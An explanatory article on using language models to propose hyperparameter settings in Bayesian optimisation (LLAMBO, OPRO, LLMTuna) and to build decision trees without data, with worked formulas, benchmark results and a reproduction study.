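# Language models as approximate Bayesian optimisers and decision-tree learners: how it is done, why it works and where it fails

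## Bayesian optimisation, decision trees and what a language model brings to them

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best settings for a process when each trial is expensive. For example, a chemist with enough reagent for thirty reactions has to decide which temperature and concentration to try next, and a bad choice wastes one of the thirty. Bayesian optimisation calculates the next choice from all the results so far. Decision tree learning produces rules for sorting cases. From a table of past patients, it can produce a rule such as "if the temperature is above 38 degrees and the neck is stiff, refer; otherwise send home", which a nurse can read, check and apply without a computer.

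Bayesian optimisation and decision-tree learning are decades old, and both usually work from measurements alone. Since 2023 researchers have also tried using general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, for either job. The model receives a written description of the problem, sometimes with a few results, and outputs the next experiment to run or a finished tree, without having been trained on the task.

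### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation is used on black-box functions, which an experimenter can measure at any setting but for which nobody has a usable formula or can calculate the slope. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes the typical case as having at most about twenty inputs and allowing a few hundred measurements, because each one takes hours, uses up laboratory materials or tires a human subject. Engineers have designed systems this way since the 1960s. In machine learning the main use is tuning hyperparameters, the settings (learning rate, number of layers) that a developer fixes before training begins. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, note that Bayesian optimisation tuned AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The optimiser needed only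 the results of games played under each configuration.

The procedure starts with a handful of measurements spread over the range of possible settings, often at random. Then it repeats four steps.

1. Fit a surrogate model to all the measurements so far. The surrogate is a cheap predictor that gives, for any untried setting, an expected result and a margin of uncertainty.
2. Score the untried settings with an acquisition function, a rule that turns the prediction and its uncertainty into one number, and pick the setting with the highest score.
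3. Run the real experiment at that setting.
4. Add the result to the data and go back to step 1.

When the budget runs out, the method usually returns the best setting measured. Steps 1 and 2 need extra computing, which is easy to justify when a real measurement means training a whole neural network. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) made that case and did much to spread the method through machine learning.

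The most common surrogate is still a Gaussian process, as *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Its mean function gives the expected result at each setting before any measurement, and its kernel sets how strongly the results at two settings are correlated. Kernels normally give nearby settings similar results. After some measurements, the prediction at a new setting is a bell curve whose centre is a weighted average of the prior mean and an estimate from the data. If the measurements contain no noise, the uncertainty is zero at every measured setting and grows with distance from those settings.

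The classic acquisition function is expected improvement, and Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. Suppose one trial remains, and the experimenter will afterwards keep the best result. If the last trial turns out worse than the current best, nothing changes and the improvement is zero. If it turns out better, the improvement is the difference. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the rule takes the average improvement over the surrogate's bell curve. For a quantity to be minimised, the average works out as

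EI(x) = (y* − μ(x)) · Φ(z) + σ(x) · φ(z), where z = (y* − μ(x)) / σ(x).

Here x is the candidate setting and y* is the lowest value measured so far. The surrogate supplies μ(x), its prediction at x, and σ(x), the standard deviation of that prediction. The ratio z is therefore the predicted improvement counted in standard deviations. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Where σ(x) is zero, at a setting already measured without noise, the expected improvement is zero too. (Frazier maximises instead of minimising, so the difference in his version has the opposite sign.)

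In an invented example of how the two terms trade off, a developer wants to lower a classifier's error rate, and the best so far is 20%. The surrogate predicts 19% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and 22% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then z is 1 for A and −0.4 for B, and the expected improvement is 1.08 points for A and 1.15 for B. The rule narrowly picks B because B is more likely to turn out much better than 20%. Trying settings where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain is called exploration, and refining settings that already look good is called exploitation. Franceschi and colleagues illustrate the alternation on a one-dimensional curve. The first proposal falls at 8.5, in a wide gap between measurements. Measuring there reduces the uncertainty, and the expected improvement then peaks near 2.7, very close to the true minimum.

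Expected improvement is the best rule only if one trial remains. With more trials left it may be shortsighted, but Frazier says that computing the best plan several steps ahead is extremely difficult in practice. People still use expected improvement because it performs well and, unlike some rivals, has no tuning parameter of its own.

Language models are often compared with four standard optimisers. GP search fits a Gaussian process to the trials and maximises an acquisition function such as expected improvement. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, splits past trials into a better and a worse group, estimates each group's density across the search space, and proposes the setting where the ratio of the better group's density to the worse group's is highest (Watanabe, 2023, *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*). SMAC uses a random forest as its surrogate, fitting decision trees to random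 resamples of the trials and taking the mean of their predictions as μ and the spread as σ. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) gives the formulas. CMA-ES draws a batch of settings from a Gaussian distribution, moves the distribution's centre towards the best of the batch, and adapts its size and shape, without fitting a surrogate (Hansen, 2016, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*).

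Which of them is best depends on the problem. The computation needed to fit a GP grows with the cube of the number of trials, and kernels are hard to design when many settings are categories or exist only if another setting has a certain value (such as the width of a third layer in a network that may have only two). Random forests cope well with such spaces, and *SMAC3* (Lindauer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2021) uses them there by default, with a GP for smooth problems with few inputs. Watanabe classes TPE as an exploitative method that tends to search locally. Snoek and colleagues found that GP search reached the minimum in fewer than half as many evaluations as TPE, but that result is from 2012 and covers two problems with few inputs. In 2021, Lindauer and colleagues still called the choice of optimiser for a given task an open question. Beating one of the four methods therefore does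 not show that a language model is better than Bayesian optimisation in general.

### Growing a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules. Each internal node holds a test on one feature, and each end point, or leaf, holds a class. The standard algorithm for growing a tree from data is CART (classification and regression trees). It starts with all the labelled cases in one group, tries every test on every feature, and keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed by class. It repeats this within each group until the group contains only one class or further splitting gains nothing.

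Gini impurity measures how mixed the classes in a group are. The course notes *The CART Algorithm* define it as G = 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k in the group. It is also the probability of mislabelling a randomly chosen member of the group if its label is drawn at random in proportion to the class shares.

In a group of ten patients, five are ill, so the Gini impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, the highest possible value with two classes. One test splits them into a group with four ill patients and one well patient, and a group with one ill and four well. Each group has an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. CART weights each group by its share of the cases, here a half, so the weighted Gini is 0.32 and the split lowers impurity by 0.18. A second test separates two patients, both ill, from the other eight, of whom three are ill and five well. The group of two has an impurity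 of 0 and the group of eight about 0.47, so the weighted Gini is 0.8 × 0.47, or roughly 0.375. CART chooses the first test because its weighted Gini is lower, even though the second produces a group in which every patient is ill.

CART chooses each split for its immediate gain and never revises it, so the finished tree may not be the best tree of its size. A worse problem in a table as small as ten patients is that a meaningless column can easily score as well as a useful one. Suppose one column holds body temperature and another records whether the patient's file number is odd, and both happen to divide the ten patients in the way just described. Both score 0.32, and nothing in the data favours temperature. A meaningless column that divides these patients five and five will separate ill from well at least this cleanly about one time in five. With ten unrelated columns of that kind, the chance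 that at least one looks as good as the real test is roughly nine in ten.

Any doctor would split on temperature rather than on whether the file number is odd, because the doctor has an inductive bias that the algorithm lacks. An inductive bias is a set of expectations that decides between hypotheses the data do not separate, and every learner needs one. CART's is a preference for splits on one feature at a time, which takes no account of what the features mean. With more patients, odd file numbers would soon stop predicting illness, but in medicine, as in chemistry, more cases are often too expensive to collect.

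### What a language model adds

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After training the weights stay fixed, and a user steers the model through the prompt, the text it receives with each request. *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling* (2025) defines in-context learning as learning from a few examples provided at the time of use, without updating any weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts it with in-weights learning, the slow adjustment that happens in training. For example, a user might list six experiments and their results in the prompt and request a seventh, and the model's suggestion can depend on all six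 even though its weights have not changed.

The suggestion also depends on the language model's prior, which is what it expects before it sees any data on the task. These expectations come from its training text rather than the prompt, for example that fever goes with infection or that a learning rate of 10 is almost certainly too high. A classical optimiser also has a prior, and *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains that knowledge about the function can enter a GP through the mean function, the kernel and the kernel's length scales, which set how quickly results change as a setting changes. In practice little knowledge enters this way. The most common mean function is a constant, which amounts to expecting the same result everywhere. *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024) also criticises Bayesian optimisation in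 general for using little prior knowledge, and gives this as one reason for LLAMBO, a system that uses a language model for parts of the loop.

Little prior knowledge enters the optimiser, partly because of its format. *HapBO* (2026) observes that an expert who knows roughly where good settings lie would naturally say so in a sentence, while a GP needs a mathematical object. A language model can use the sentence directly, and can write a comparable one itself from the task description. This should help most when there are few measurements, because the surrogate is then least reliable. *Position: Leverage Foundational Models for Black-Box Optimization* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2024) adds that priors designed by hand are laborious to make and may fit one family of problems but fail on the next, whereas a model can learn its priors from text, documents and records of past experiments. The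 same knowledge can be used to build trees. For example, a model trained on text about infections can write a plausible triage tree from the column names alone.

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, describe both kinds of optimiser in similar notation. A classical method chooses the next candidate as x = q(θ), where θ is the method's fitted state (the surrogate in a GP search, or the sampling distribution in CMA-ES) and q is the rule that turns this state into a proposal. After the measurement y, an update rule U replaces θ with U(θ, x, y). A language model chooses x = q(θ, c), where θ is the frozen weights and c is the context, meaning everything in the prompt. A new result changes only c. The language model also starts with information about the task, which the classical optimiser lacks.

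The contrast needs two qualifications. Classical optimisation usually starts with no knowledge of the problem, but a practitioner can give a GP an informed mean function. And frozen weights do not by themselves prevent learning. With a fixed kernel, a GP's next proposal is a fixed function of the past results, just as a language model's is. Redko and colleagues write that feedback can change the model's input but not how the model processes it. This is true of the weights, but it is also true of the GP's formula. The difference is that the GP's function is known to apply the laws of probability to a stated prior. The language model's function came from training on text and nobody wrote it down, so only experiments can show whether it weighs six results sensibly.

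### What "approximate Bayesian" claims

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior, or belief after seeing the evidence, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Suppose a learner starts with odds of four to one that a small learning rate suits a network better than a large one. A training run then gives a result that is three times as likely if the large rate is better, so the odds fall to four to three. A second such result makes them four to nine, and the learner should now favour the large rate.

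A GP carries out this calculation explicitly for every setting at once. A language model generates text one token at a time, and no step computes a posterior over learning rates or trees. Calling it an approximate Bayesian optimiser is a claim that it behaves roughly like a learner that starts with a prior and updates it on the evidence. In the example, its advice should favour the small rate before any run, become uncertain after the first contrary result and change at about the second. Theoretical work, mostly on toy problems, supports this claim by treating in-context learning as inference about hidden features of the task, and *Belief Dynamics* extends this account to large models.

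Almost any sequence of choices looks Bayesian if the observer can pick the prior afterwards. The claim that a language model approximates Bayesian optimisation is therefore meaningful only if the prior is fixed first, for instance from the model's suggestions before it has seen any results, and if its later choices then change as that prior and the evidence require. A model with an excellent prior could still update poorly. It would start with settings an expert might choose, but still be proposing similar ones after twenty disappointing results.

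## Running Bayesian optimisation through prompts

LLAMBO (Liu et al., 2024) keeps the Bayesian optimisation loop but uses a language model to supply the starting points, candidate settings and predicted scores. An ordinary program still runs the trials, records the results and calculates expected improvement. Suppose a developer is tuning a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The developer wants the settings that give the lowest error on one dataset and can do about thirty training runs.

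### Writing the problem as text

The program builds each prompt from a problem description, the history of trials and some instructions. The description consists of a model card and a data card. The model card gives the machine-learning model being tuned, the settings that can vary, their ranges and the metric used to judge the results. In Bayesmark, a public collection of tuning tasks, a random forest has six settings, including the maximum depth of each tree, from 1 to 15, and the smallest share of the cases that a node must hold before it can split. The data card gives the number of rows, the number of numerical and categorical features, and the balance of the classes, but includes no rows from the dataset.

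The prompt lists past trials as plain text, with one entry per trial, such as "max_depth is 8, min_samples_split is 0.1, error is 0.14". These entries serve as examples for in-context learning, and the prompt ends with an unfinished entry for the model to complete. The model outputs a score if that entry has only settings, or settings if it has only a score. LLAMBO uses both versions. The instructions specify the reply format so that a program can extract the answer.

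### LLAMBO's three components

For a warm start, the program prompts the model for a few "diverse yet effective" configurations and runs those first. Liu and colleagues compared three amounts of context: the tuning problem without any dataset details, the problem with a data card, and the problem with a data card plus statistics such as how many features correlate strongly with the target. They gave five starting points of each kind to a GP search and to TPE, and measured regret, the gap between the best result found so far and the best possible one. Even without dataset details, the model's points led to lower regret than random points or evenly spaced designs. Dataset details lowered it further, mostly in the first five trials.

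The model's starting points were also less spread out than random ones, because its values for different settings were correlated. A search that starts from clustered points initially covers less of the space than one that starts from an even spread, which is a disadvantage if the model's expectations are wrong for the dataset.

Once some results exist, each new trial begins with the candidate sampler. The program chooses a target score, writes it into the unfinished entry, and lets the model complete the entry with settings that might achieve it. The target is

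s′ = s_min − α × (s_max − s_min),

where s_min is the lowest error so far, s_max is the highest, and α is a number that the developer picks. Suppose the errors so far run from 0.10 to 0.30, a range of 0.20. With α = 0.01 the target is 0.10 − 0.002 = 0.098. With α = −0.2 it is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14.

No trial in the prompt has reached an error of 0.098, so the model has to extrapolate. If the error fell steadily as tree depth increased from three to nine, the model might propose an untried depth of eleven. A target of 0.14 lies inside the observed range. The prompt may contain trials with errors of 0.13 and 0.15, and the model can propose settings similar to both. The new trial may still beat 0.10, because its actual error need not match the target.

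Liu and colleagues tested how α affects the candidates. As α rose from −0.5 to 0, both the average and the best candidate improved. Above 0 the average got worse, although the best single candidates came at α = 0.01. The candidates also became less diverse as α rose. At −0.2 they covered about the same region as the best fifth of the sampled points, while at 0.01 they fell outside it. The researchers chose −0.1 for complete searches, which gives a target of 0.12 in the example. TPE, which inspired this sampler, can only draw from the region of its better group and cannot aim at a particular score.

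The sampler produces twenty candidates, and the surrogate ranks them. For each candidate, the program writes the settings into the unfinished entry, and the model completes it with a predicted score. A single prediction gives no measure of uncertainty, so the program repeats the request ten times. The answers vary because the model's output is partly random. The formula for expected improvement uses their mean as μ and their standard deviation as σ.

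When every request listed the examples in the same order, the ten answers agreed too closely, and the surrogate was overconfident. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the order of the examples, which is known to affect a language model's output. The final version therefore shuffles the examples before each request, so predictions that depend heavily on the order vary widely. Shuffling made the predictions more accurate and the uncertainty more realistic, though still less well calibrated than a GP's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure has no grounding in probability theory, and they compare it with SMAC, which also measures uncertainty by the disagreement among predictors.

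Expected improvement rewards a wide spread of answers, so the program may pass over a candidate worth trying if its ten answers agree only because the model tends to repeat itself.

Liu and colleagues also built a surrogate that predicts no score at all. It starts from TPE's two densities, l(h) for the good trials at setting h and g(h) for the others. If a share γ of the trials counts as good, expected improvement is proportional to

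1 / (γ + (1 − γ) × g(h) / l(h)).

By Bayes' rule, l(h) = p(good | h) × p(h) / γ and g(h) = p(not good | h) × p(h) / (1 − γ). Substituting both cancels p(h), and the expression reduces to p(good | h) / γ. Ranking candidates by expected improvement is therefore the same as ranking them by their probability of being good. The program can replace each score in the history with 1 (in the best quarter) or 0, have the model output 1 or 0 for each candidate, and average the answers for that candidate. In one run on each of 25 tasks, the version that predicts scores did better, and Liu and colleagues used it from then on. They suspect that the 1-or-0 version did worse because three quarters of its examples are labelled 0, and language models tend to favour the more common label.

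### Letting the model name the next point

A simpler design drops the surrogate and the acquisition function. The prompt contains the problem and the history, and the model outputs the next point to try. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design as OPRO (optimisation by prompting). In one test, the model had to find the slope and intercept of a line through fifty data points. It saw only slope-intercept pairs and the error each pair gave, not the data or the formula. Each search started from five random pairs. At every step, the prompt held the best twenty pairs so far, with the best one last, and the model produced up to eight new pairs for the program to evaluate.

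GPT-4 found the best pair after trying 17 different pairs on average when the answer lay in the middle of the starting region, and after 116 when it lay far outside. In route planning with ten cities, OPRO found the shortest route on all five problems with each of the three models tested. With fifty cities, GPT-4's routes were on average 11% longer than the best possible and GPT-3.5's were 133% longer, while a simple hand-written heuristic came within 10%. Yang and colleagues mainly used OPRO to improve the wording of prompts, a problem for which no specialised solver exists, and did not aim to beat such solvers on other problems.

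OPRO has no σ to steer exploration, but the developer can raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model's output more random, or request several proposals at once. When Yang and colleagues used OPRO to improve prompts, listing past attempts from worst to best worked better than the reverse or a random order, perhaps because text near the end of a prompt has more influence on the output. OPRO benefits from this sensitivity to order, which LLAMBO averages out by shuffling.

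Direct proposal is now common enough to serve as a baseline. *STaSBO* (2026), which uses a language model to plan the strategy of a Bayesian optimiser, compares against it under the name "Direct LLM". Later versions mostly change what the prompt contains. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) deals with choosing a learning algorithm and its settings together. Its prompt includes past trials of only the algorithm in question, written as attempts. Each attempt gives the old settings and score, the new settings and score, and a comment on the change. The prompt also gives one configuration to modify and an instruction to warm up, explore or exploit.

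Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, wrote a tool called LLMTuna to tune the training of their own language models. At each step, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives all trials so far in the order they ran, a description of each setting with its limits, and a summary of the training code. It outputs one configuration. A search ends after thirty trials, or earlier if five proposals in a row fail to improve the validation score by more than 0.001. In a comparison with TPE on one problem, LLMTuna reached a loss of 0.9780 (lower is better) at its tenth trial, while TPE reached 0.9808 at its twenty-second and did not improve in the remaining eight.

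That comparison covers a single problem, and LLMTuna's prompt included information that TPE lacked. It contained the summary of the code and, for searches over eight settings, a statement that three of them account for most of the result. Some of LLMTuna's advantage may therefore come from the researchers' prior knowledge. They could build the same knowledge into a standard optimiser by narrowing its search ranges, but adding a sentence to a prompt takes less work.

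Direct proposal needs far fewer model calls than LLAMBO, but it gives the developer less to check. With LLAMBO, a developer can compare each trial's result with the predicted mean and spread, whereas direct proposal provides only the proposal and any reasons the model wrote beside it. According to *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026), language models that do the whole job of the optimiser generally lack calibrated uncertainty, a principled balance between exploration and exploitation, and sample efficiency.

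### LLAMBO's results with GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues ran complete LLAMBO searches with an early version of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The main test used 25 public tasks from Bayesmark, which paired five datasets with five kinds of machine-learning model. They ran each search for 25 trials and repeated it five times per task. All methods started from the same five random points, so LLAMBO did not use its warm start. Its average regret was lower than that of TPE, SMAC and two GP methods, and its lead was clearest in the early trials. A second benchmark with 24 more tasks showed the same pattern.

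LLAMBO's results vary widely between tasks. The table gives its average rank among ten optimisers at the end of the search (1 is best) and the best rank any other optimiser achieved.

| Model being tuned | LLAMBO, public data | Best other, public data | LLAMBO, private and synthetic data | Best other, private and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2.02 | 3.66 (GP) | 3.35 | 4.78 (GP) |
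| Random forest | 3.64 | 4.90 (GP) | 2.08 | 4.52 (GP) |
| Neural network | 5.06 | 4.40 (GP) | 4.10 | 4.25 (GP) |
| Support vector machine | 4.82 | 4.64 (TPE) | 4.88 | 2.32 (GP) |

LLAMBO did best on tree-based models. On the support vector machine, a classifier with only three settings to tune, a GP did much better than LLAMBO on the private and synthetic data. Liu and colleagues have no firm explanation for the difference.

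Liu and colleagues added private and synthetic datasets because GPT-3.5 may have seen good settings for Bayesmark's public datasets, such as Iris and Wine, in its training text. Those two appear in many tutorials. The three private datasets hold medical records, and the researchers generated the synthetic ones from mathematical test functions. LLAMBO also had the lowest average regret on these, so its performance did not come only from memorised results. This does not show how much came from general knowledge of random forests and how much from learning from the trials in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested that by replacing the names of the settings with symbols, which made the surrogate's predictions worse.

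### The 2025 reproduction

*Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) reran LLAMBO's published code with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B instead of GPT-3.5. It tested the components separately and gives no results for a complete LLAMBO search, so it does not show whether LLAMBO's overall advantage holds with Llama.

Two of the three components worked well again. Starting points from the language model again led to lower regret in the early trials than random or evenly spaced ones, with less variation between runs. They worked best when the prompt included the fullest description of the dataset. The model's points were about as diverse as evenly spaced ones, whereas GPT-3.5's had been less diverse than random ones. The candidate sampler again proposed better settings on average than TPE or random sampling. Removing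 the problem description and the names of the settings again made the predictions worse.

Rychert and colleagues describe their reproduction as broadly confirming LLAMBO's main claims, but they found the opposite for its surrogate. Liu and colleagues had found the surrogate more accurate than a GP or SMAC at every history length they tried, from five trials to thirty, with the largest lead when trials were few. In the reproduction, SMAC was the most accurate and the GP had the best-calibrated uncertainty. LLAMBO's surrogate was weak when it had few trials to go on, though it improved as the history grew, and its intervals were too narrow.

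Their explanation is that a GP or a random forest fits the task's numerical data directly, while LLAMBO's strength is general knowledge of what the settings mean. This knowledge helps it propose sensible settings, but may not be enough to predict whether a configuration's error will be 0.12 or 0.13. They did not test this explanation, and the change from GPT-3.5 to Llama could also account for the difference. Either way, a developer who adopts LLAMBO has more reason to trust the settings it proposes than its predictions.

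Smaller models could not run the loop. Rychert and colleagues tried Gemma 27B and Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompts. Both often returned replies that the program could not parse, or configurations with settings missing. The scores they predicted did not correlate with the real ones, and they ranked nearly identical candidates very differently from one request to the next. With such predictions, expected improvement picks candidates more or less at random. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated OPRO's experiments on improving prompts and found that small models have trouble with direct proposal too. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) cites both studies as evidence of the limits of language models as optimisers.

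### Failures in practice

Unlike a standard optimiser, which searches only within the ranges the developer sets, a language model can output anything, so the program has to check every proposal. Liu and colleagues found that 91.6% of LLAMBO's candidates were both new and within the allowed ranges when the prompt contained the full instructions. This fell to 69.3% when they kept the format rules but removed the advice on which points to propose. That advice is to avoid rounded values and the ends of each range, so the sampler is less likely to propose the best setting if it lies at the end of a range.

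Malformed replies are the easiest failure to prevent. LLMTuna calls the model through an interface that requires a value for every setting in a fixed structure, so no setting can be missing. Duplicates are harder to prevent with instructions. In OPRO, models sometimes repeated an old pair although they were told to propose a new one, even when their reply included the sentence "I will provide a new pair that is different". Repeats almost disappeared when the model compared the new pair with each old one in its reply. It is simpler for the program to check for duplicates and request another proposal when it finds one.

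Some of the models' replies in OPRO also included an invented, incorrect value for the function at a point. The program should therefore record only scores that it has measured.

A proposal can be valid and new without bringing the search closer to the optimum. OPRO's searches for the line got stuck when all the pairs in the prompt had the same wrong slope, or when the best pairs all had slopes that were too low and intercepts that were too high. Keeping more past trials in the prompt helped with the first problem, and sampling several proposals per step helped with the second. Searches also often got stuck on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem whose low values lie along a narrow curved valley. From starting points between 10 and 20, the models cut both inputs to about zero, which greatly lowered the function's value. They often stayed there because they could reach the minimum,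 at x = 20 and y = 400, only by following the valley.

In a laboratory, an invalid proposal can be dangerous as well as wasteful. Yang, Ge and colleagues (2025), who built *Reasoning BO* for chemistry and other experimental sciences, warn that a language model's invented suggestions may break the constraints of the field and compromise safety, and that the model may have seen the test problems during training. After the first few points, their system therefore takes its candidates from a standard optimiser and uses the language model to choose among them.

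The last practical problem is the number and length of model calls. With twenty candidates and ten predictions for each, LLAMBO needs 220 model outputs to choose one experiment, or about 5,500 for a search of 25 trials. Each prompt also contains the whole history, so prompts grow longer with every trial. OPRO needs eight outputs per step and LLMTuna needs one. Liu and colleagues found that LLAMBO took longer per trial than any standard method they timed, but they argue that this matters little when the experiment itself takes most of the time or money. It matters much more for a small random forest that trains in a second, because the developer could try thousands of random configurations in the same time. Developers can limit the calls by giving a growing share of the trials to a GP, as Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025) do in *LLINBO*, because they found that the language model's advantage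 shrinks as results accumulate.

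## Getting a decision tree from a language model without data

A language model can write a decision tree from the column names alone. Researchers call this zero-shot induction because the model gets no labelled cases. Tuning a random forest through prompts, by contrast, still requires a training run for every proposal. A clinic can run the finished tree on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send patient records to the company that operates the model.

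There are two published procedures for getting a decision tree from a language model without data. In one, the model writes the complete tree in a single reply. In the other, the model supplies one estimate at a time, and ordinary code builds the tree from them.

### The whole tree in one reply

In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2025) use a single prompt to request a tree built from the most important features. The prompt gives a maximum depth and the target, for example "whether the patient needs a referral". It then gives one example tree and the names of the columns for the new tree, with units or possible categories in brackets where they apply, such as "temperature (°C)" or "neck stiffness (yes, no)". The prompt ends with "Decision tree:", which the model continues.

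The example is a tree for Iris, a classic table of flower measurements. The tree assigns flowers with petals up to 0.80 cm wide to one species, those between 0.80 and 1.75 cm to another, and the rest to a third. The example mainly shows the layout, with one test per line and indentation for each level.

A doctor can read the tree in the reply, but a program cannot run it, so a further request asks the model to rewrite it as a Python function that takes one case and returns a class. Knauer and colleagues kept the two steps separate so that the strict format of code would not interfere with writing the tree. When the result was not a valid tree, they asked again, needing at most five extra attempts per tree. This check finds syntax errors but not wrong thresholds.

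Knauer and colleagues tested how each part of the prompt affects the tree's F1 score. For one class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the tree's predictions of that class that are correct) and recall (the share of that class's cases that the tree finds). They averaged F1 over the classes, and a perfect score is 1. Removing the example tree from the prompt lowered the score by 0.12 to 0.19, depending on the language model, and adding one or two more examples lowered it by up to 0.16. Tree depths other than two did not improve the score, nor did more randomness in the replies.

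### One split at a time

Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025) follow the steps of CART in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, but they use a language model, GPT-4o mini, to supply the numbers that CART would count from a table.

1. For each column, the model proposes a threshold that should separate the classes.
2. For each of the two branches that this creates, the model estimates the probability of each class.
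3. Ordinary code calculates the Gini impurity of both branches, combines the two values into one score per column, and picks the column with the lowest score.
4. The procedure repeats inside each branch until one class reaches a probability of 0.9 or the tree reaches its depth limit.

When the model builds the tree step by step, a developer can inspect every estimate, which is impossible when the model writes the whole tree at once. The step-by-step procedure needs many more requests, however, because the model has to consider each column again at each node. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) timed both procedures in *From Prompts to Trees*. For a diabetes dataset with eight columns, the single prompt and its conversion to code took 44 seconds and about 4,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). The step-by-step procedure took 17 minutes and 108,000 tokens. For a spam dataset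 with 18 columns, it took 67 minutes and 454,000 tokens. The procedure only has to run once, because the finished tree runs without the model.

In step 3, the code cannot calculate the weighted Gini that CART uses, because without data the share of cases reaching each branch is unknown. Carrasco and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean of the two branches' impurities, which is 2ab / (a + b) for impurities a and b. This is never more than twice the smaller impurity, so a split with one very pure branch scores well however impure the other branch is.

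In an invented example, the model has estimated the probability of illness in each branch of two possible splits.

| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of illness in the two branches | 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.85 and 0.15 |
| Gini impurity of the two branches | 0.0198 and 0.50 | 0.255 and 0.255 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.038 | 0.255 |
| Weighted Gini, if A's 0.99 branch holds a tenth of the cases | 0.452 | 0.255 |
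| Share of cases classified correctly, on the same condition | 55% | 85% |

The harmonic mean picks split A by a wide margin. CART would pick split B, because nine tenths of the patients end up in A's impure branch, where the tree can only guess. A would have the lower weighted Gini only if its pure branch held more than about 51% of the patients. If the model gives a class a probability of exactly 1 in some branch, that split scores zero and no other split can beat it, even if only one patient in a thousand reaches that branch. Language models are often overconfident in such estimates, so this could happen in practice.

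A poor split does less damage if the tree can still grow. After split A, the code can apply split B to the large mixed branch and get about the same result as B alone, one level deeper. But readable trees have two or three levels, so one wasted level is a large part of the tree, and a poor split at the last level can't be corrected.

The missing shares can be calculated from the model's probability estimates. Suppose the model estimates that 55% of the whole group is ill, and that split A gives one branch with 99% ill and another with 50%. The 99% branch must then hold (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.99 − 0.50) of the cases, or about a tenth. The estimate for the whole group comes from the level above, except at the top of the tree, where it takes one extra question. A share below 0 or above 1 would mean that the model's estimates contradict each other. When the two branches have nearly equal probabilities,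 a small error changes the share a lot, but such a split barely lowers impurity and would not be chosen anyway. Like the rest of the procedure, this calculation depends on the model's probabilities being roughly right.

### Fifteen small datasets

Knauer and colleagues tested their prompt on 13 public and 2 private datasets with four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o1-preview. All trees had a depth of two, so each case goes through at most two tests. They mainly compared these trees with optimal classification trees, which an algorithm fits to labelled data by searching for the best tree as a whole. The algorithm was trained on two thirds of each dataset, and every method was scored on the remaining third, over five random divisions of the data.

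The zero-shot trees were clearly worse than the data-driven trees overall. The median difference in F1 was 0.22 for Claude, 0.20 for Gemini, 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for o1-preview. On 4 of the 15 datasets, however, the four models' average score was higher than the data-driven tree's. Those datasets are the first four rows of this table, and the other rows are a selection from the remaining eleven.

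| Dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Optimal tree from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain after injury (private) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Knee ligament injury (private) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Boxing | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Solvency of Japanese firms | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Penguin species | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
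| Bankruptcy | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Irish schoolchildren | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Heart disease | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Congressional votes | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The zero-shot trees, which rely on knowledge from text, beat the data-driven tree where it scored poorly, between 0.43 and 0.67. They did worse when there were enough labelled cases to learn a good rule.

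The choice of datasets also affects how well these results generalise. Knauer and colleagues used only public datasets with at most 500 cases and meaningful column names, on which a tree of depth one or two could reach an F1 of at least 0.8 on its training data. A good short tree was therefore known to exist for every public dataset they used, but many real tables have none. The F1 requirement also helped the data-driven trees by excluding tables they could not fit. Some models' training data included several of the public datasets, so the scores on those may be too high.

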